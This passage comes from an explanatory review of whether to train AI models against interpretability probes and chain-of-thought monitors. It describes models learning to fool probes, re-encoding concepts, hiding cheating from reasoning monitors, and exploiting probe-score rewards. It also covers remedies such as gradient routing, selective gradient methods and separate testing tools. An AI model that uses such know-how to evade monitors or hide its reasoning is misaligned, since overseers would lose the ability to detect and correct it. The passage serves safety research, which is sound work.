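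Byrnes defends a different design, based on human compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. He concludes that the brain's reward system can respond to a learned belief, much as a reward in training can respond to a probe's score.

He argues that this doesn't teach the brain to hide the belief from its own reward system, because rewards change only desires, meaning how good or bad a thought or plan seems. Beliefs change when predictions turn out wrong, so a painful belief about a friend isn't under direct pressure to take a form that no longer hurts.

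Language models have no such separation. The same weights determine what a model represents and what it tends to do, so a reward can change both. Prasad and colleagues' frozen copy is a partial substitute, but it stops learning, whereas a person keeps updating their beliefs. A commenter suggested gradient routing, a method that limits which weights a given update can change. Rewards from a probe could then change only the weights responsible for desires, though the commenter said it is unclear whether a model has such weights.

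Even a full separation would not solve the problem in Byrnes's footnote, that rewards reinforce a deceptive plan if the probe misses it. He adds that a system might also reach such a plan gradually, if plans partway there earn some reward. He accepts that people do something similar, for example when they fully understand that someone is angry but have learned to avoid the emotional reaction. The human case therefore shows that a reward can depend on beliefs without corrupting them, but it is weaker evidence that the resulting behavior will be good.

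A commenter in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a forum thread from February 2026, also accepts that some ways of connecting interpretability to rewards make things worse. The commenter suspects that a general theory could distinguish the good ways from the bad, and thinks it would come more from studying how learning systems are designed than from ordinary interpretability research.

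### Methods that do not fight gradient descent

Goodfire's co-founder Thomas McGrath also accepts part of the criticism. He writes in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that if developers simply send the gradient through a probe, the model will learn to fool the probe. The essay, online by early February 2026, proposes methods that don't fight gradient descent. McGrath argues that if the training data require a concept, a model blocked from representing it one way will find another, so the developer should change what the data teach.

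McGrath's example is a set of texts that solve math problems in pirate slang. Ordinary training on them teaches both math and pirate slang. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many directions with labels such as "pirate speech". For a direction v, it estimates the effect of a training text as

(1/T) Σ z_t (v·g_t),

where T is the number of tokens, z_t is how active the direction is at token t, and g_t is the gradient there. A developer could then keep the update's effect on math and discard its effect on style. Removing the pirate directions from the gradient fails, McGrath says, because the model routes around the gap. He says that other algorithms succeed, but gives no measurements for them.

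His main evidence is the hallucination experiment, where he says the method kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. Because the experiment used a frozen copy, this result is encouraging about evasive text but provides little evidence about re-encoding.

Another weakness of the selective method is that a developer can discard only the effects that the tools identify. If training on a text also changes the model along directions that are unlabeled or mislabeled, those changes remain, and the developer may not notice them. Goodfire acknowledges that the meaning of a direction can also drift during training, leaving the tools out of date.

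McGrath also addresses the worry about losing an independent check by suggesting training with one set of tools and testing with another. The training tools have to use little compute because they run throughout training, while a test before release can be slow and thorough. For testing, he would use activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and AI agents that investigate a model at length.

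This would satisfy Kokotajlo's rule if the tools fail in different ways. McGrath acknowledges that the most successful interpretability tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so several of them could fail at once on a model that violated it. He calls all such solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them to train a frontier model.

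### Chain of thought and what developers say they do

Critics of probe training often cite a finding about chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained against a monitor of this reasoning could keep cheating without revealing it there.

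The parallel is close for evasive text, since in both cases training selects wording that gets a low score, but it is weaker for re-encoding. A chain of thought consists of sampled tokens, so policy-gradient training can directly reward a version that conceals a plan. Activations aren't sampled, and as the training equations show, changes to them don't get this direct credit. The remedies also differ, because a new probe may find a concept that has moved to another direction, while a new monitor can't find reasoning that the model no longer writes down.

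Losing the chain of thought would also do more harm today, because people can read it without special tools and Nanda considers it clearly useful for oversight. He doesn't yet say that about most work on model internals.

In *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, Kaufmann and colleagues offer a way to predict when rewards on the chain of thought will make it less informative. They found that the rewards had this effect when they conflicted with the rewards on the final output, and they predict no such effect when the two are unrelated or agree. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes the paper's abstract. Kokotajlo similarly advises against mixing rewards for the reasoning with rewards for the result.

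Applied to probes, this explanation fits the programming experiments, where cheating earned the task reward and the probe penalized it. But conflict between rewards can't be the whole explanation, because Yeung and Ramaswamy used the probe score as the only reward and their model still learned to exploit it.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports that OpenAI, in its paper on deliberative alignment, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic have both said that the judge scoring a model's answers during alignment training doesn't see its chain of thought. The post adds that Anthropic has repeatedly trained on the chain of thought by accident, so a developer with such a rule may still break it unintentionally. A rule about chain of thought also doesn't imply a similar rule about probes.

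Nanda wrote that Anthropic had only recently begun to mention uses of interpretability in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and that he considered them experimental. He would be very surprised if developers trained frontier models on their internals in the near future, because it would complicate training systems that are already delicate and expensive. A commenter estimated that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days at most. Nanda conceded that this would be much easier than sending a gradient through the probe, but still expected developers to do it only for a significant gain.

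Another comment noted that developers already train on something like a probe, since a reward model is often a language model with a linear layer on its final activations. But a reward model is usually a separate network, like the one that Papadatos and Freedman probed, so it is a much stronger precedent for frozen-copy readings than for live readings.
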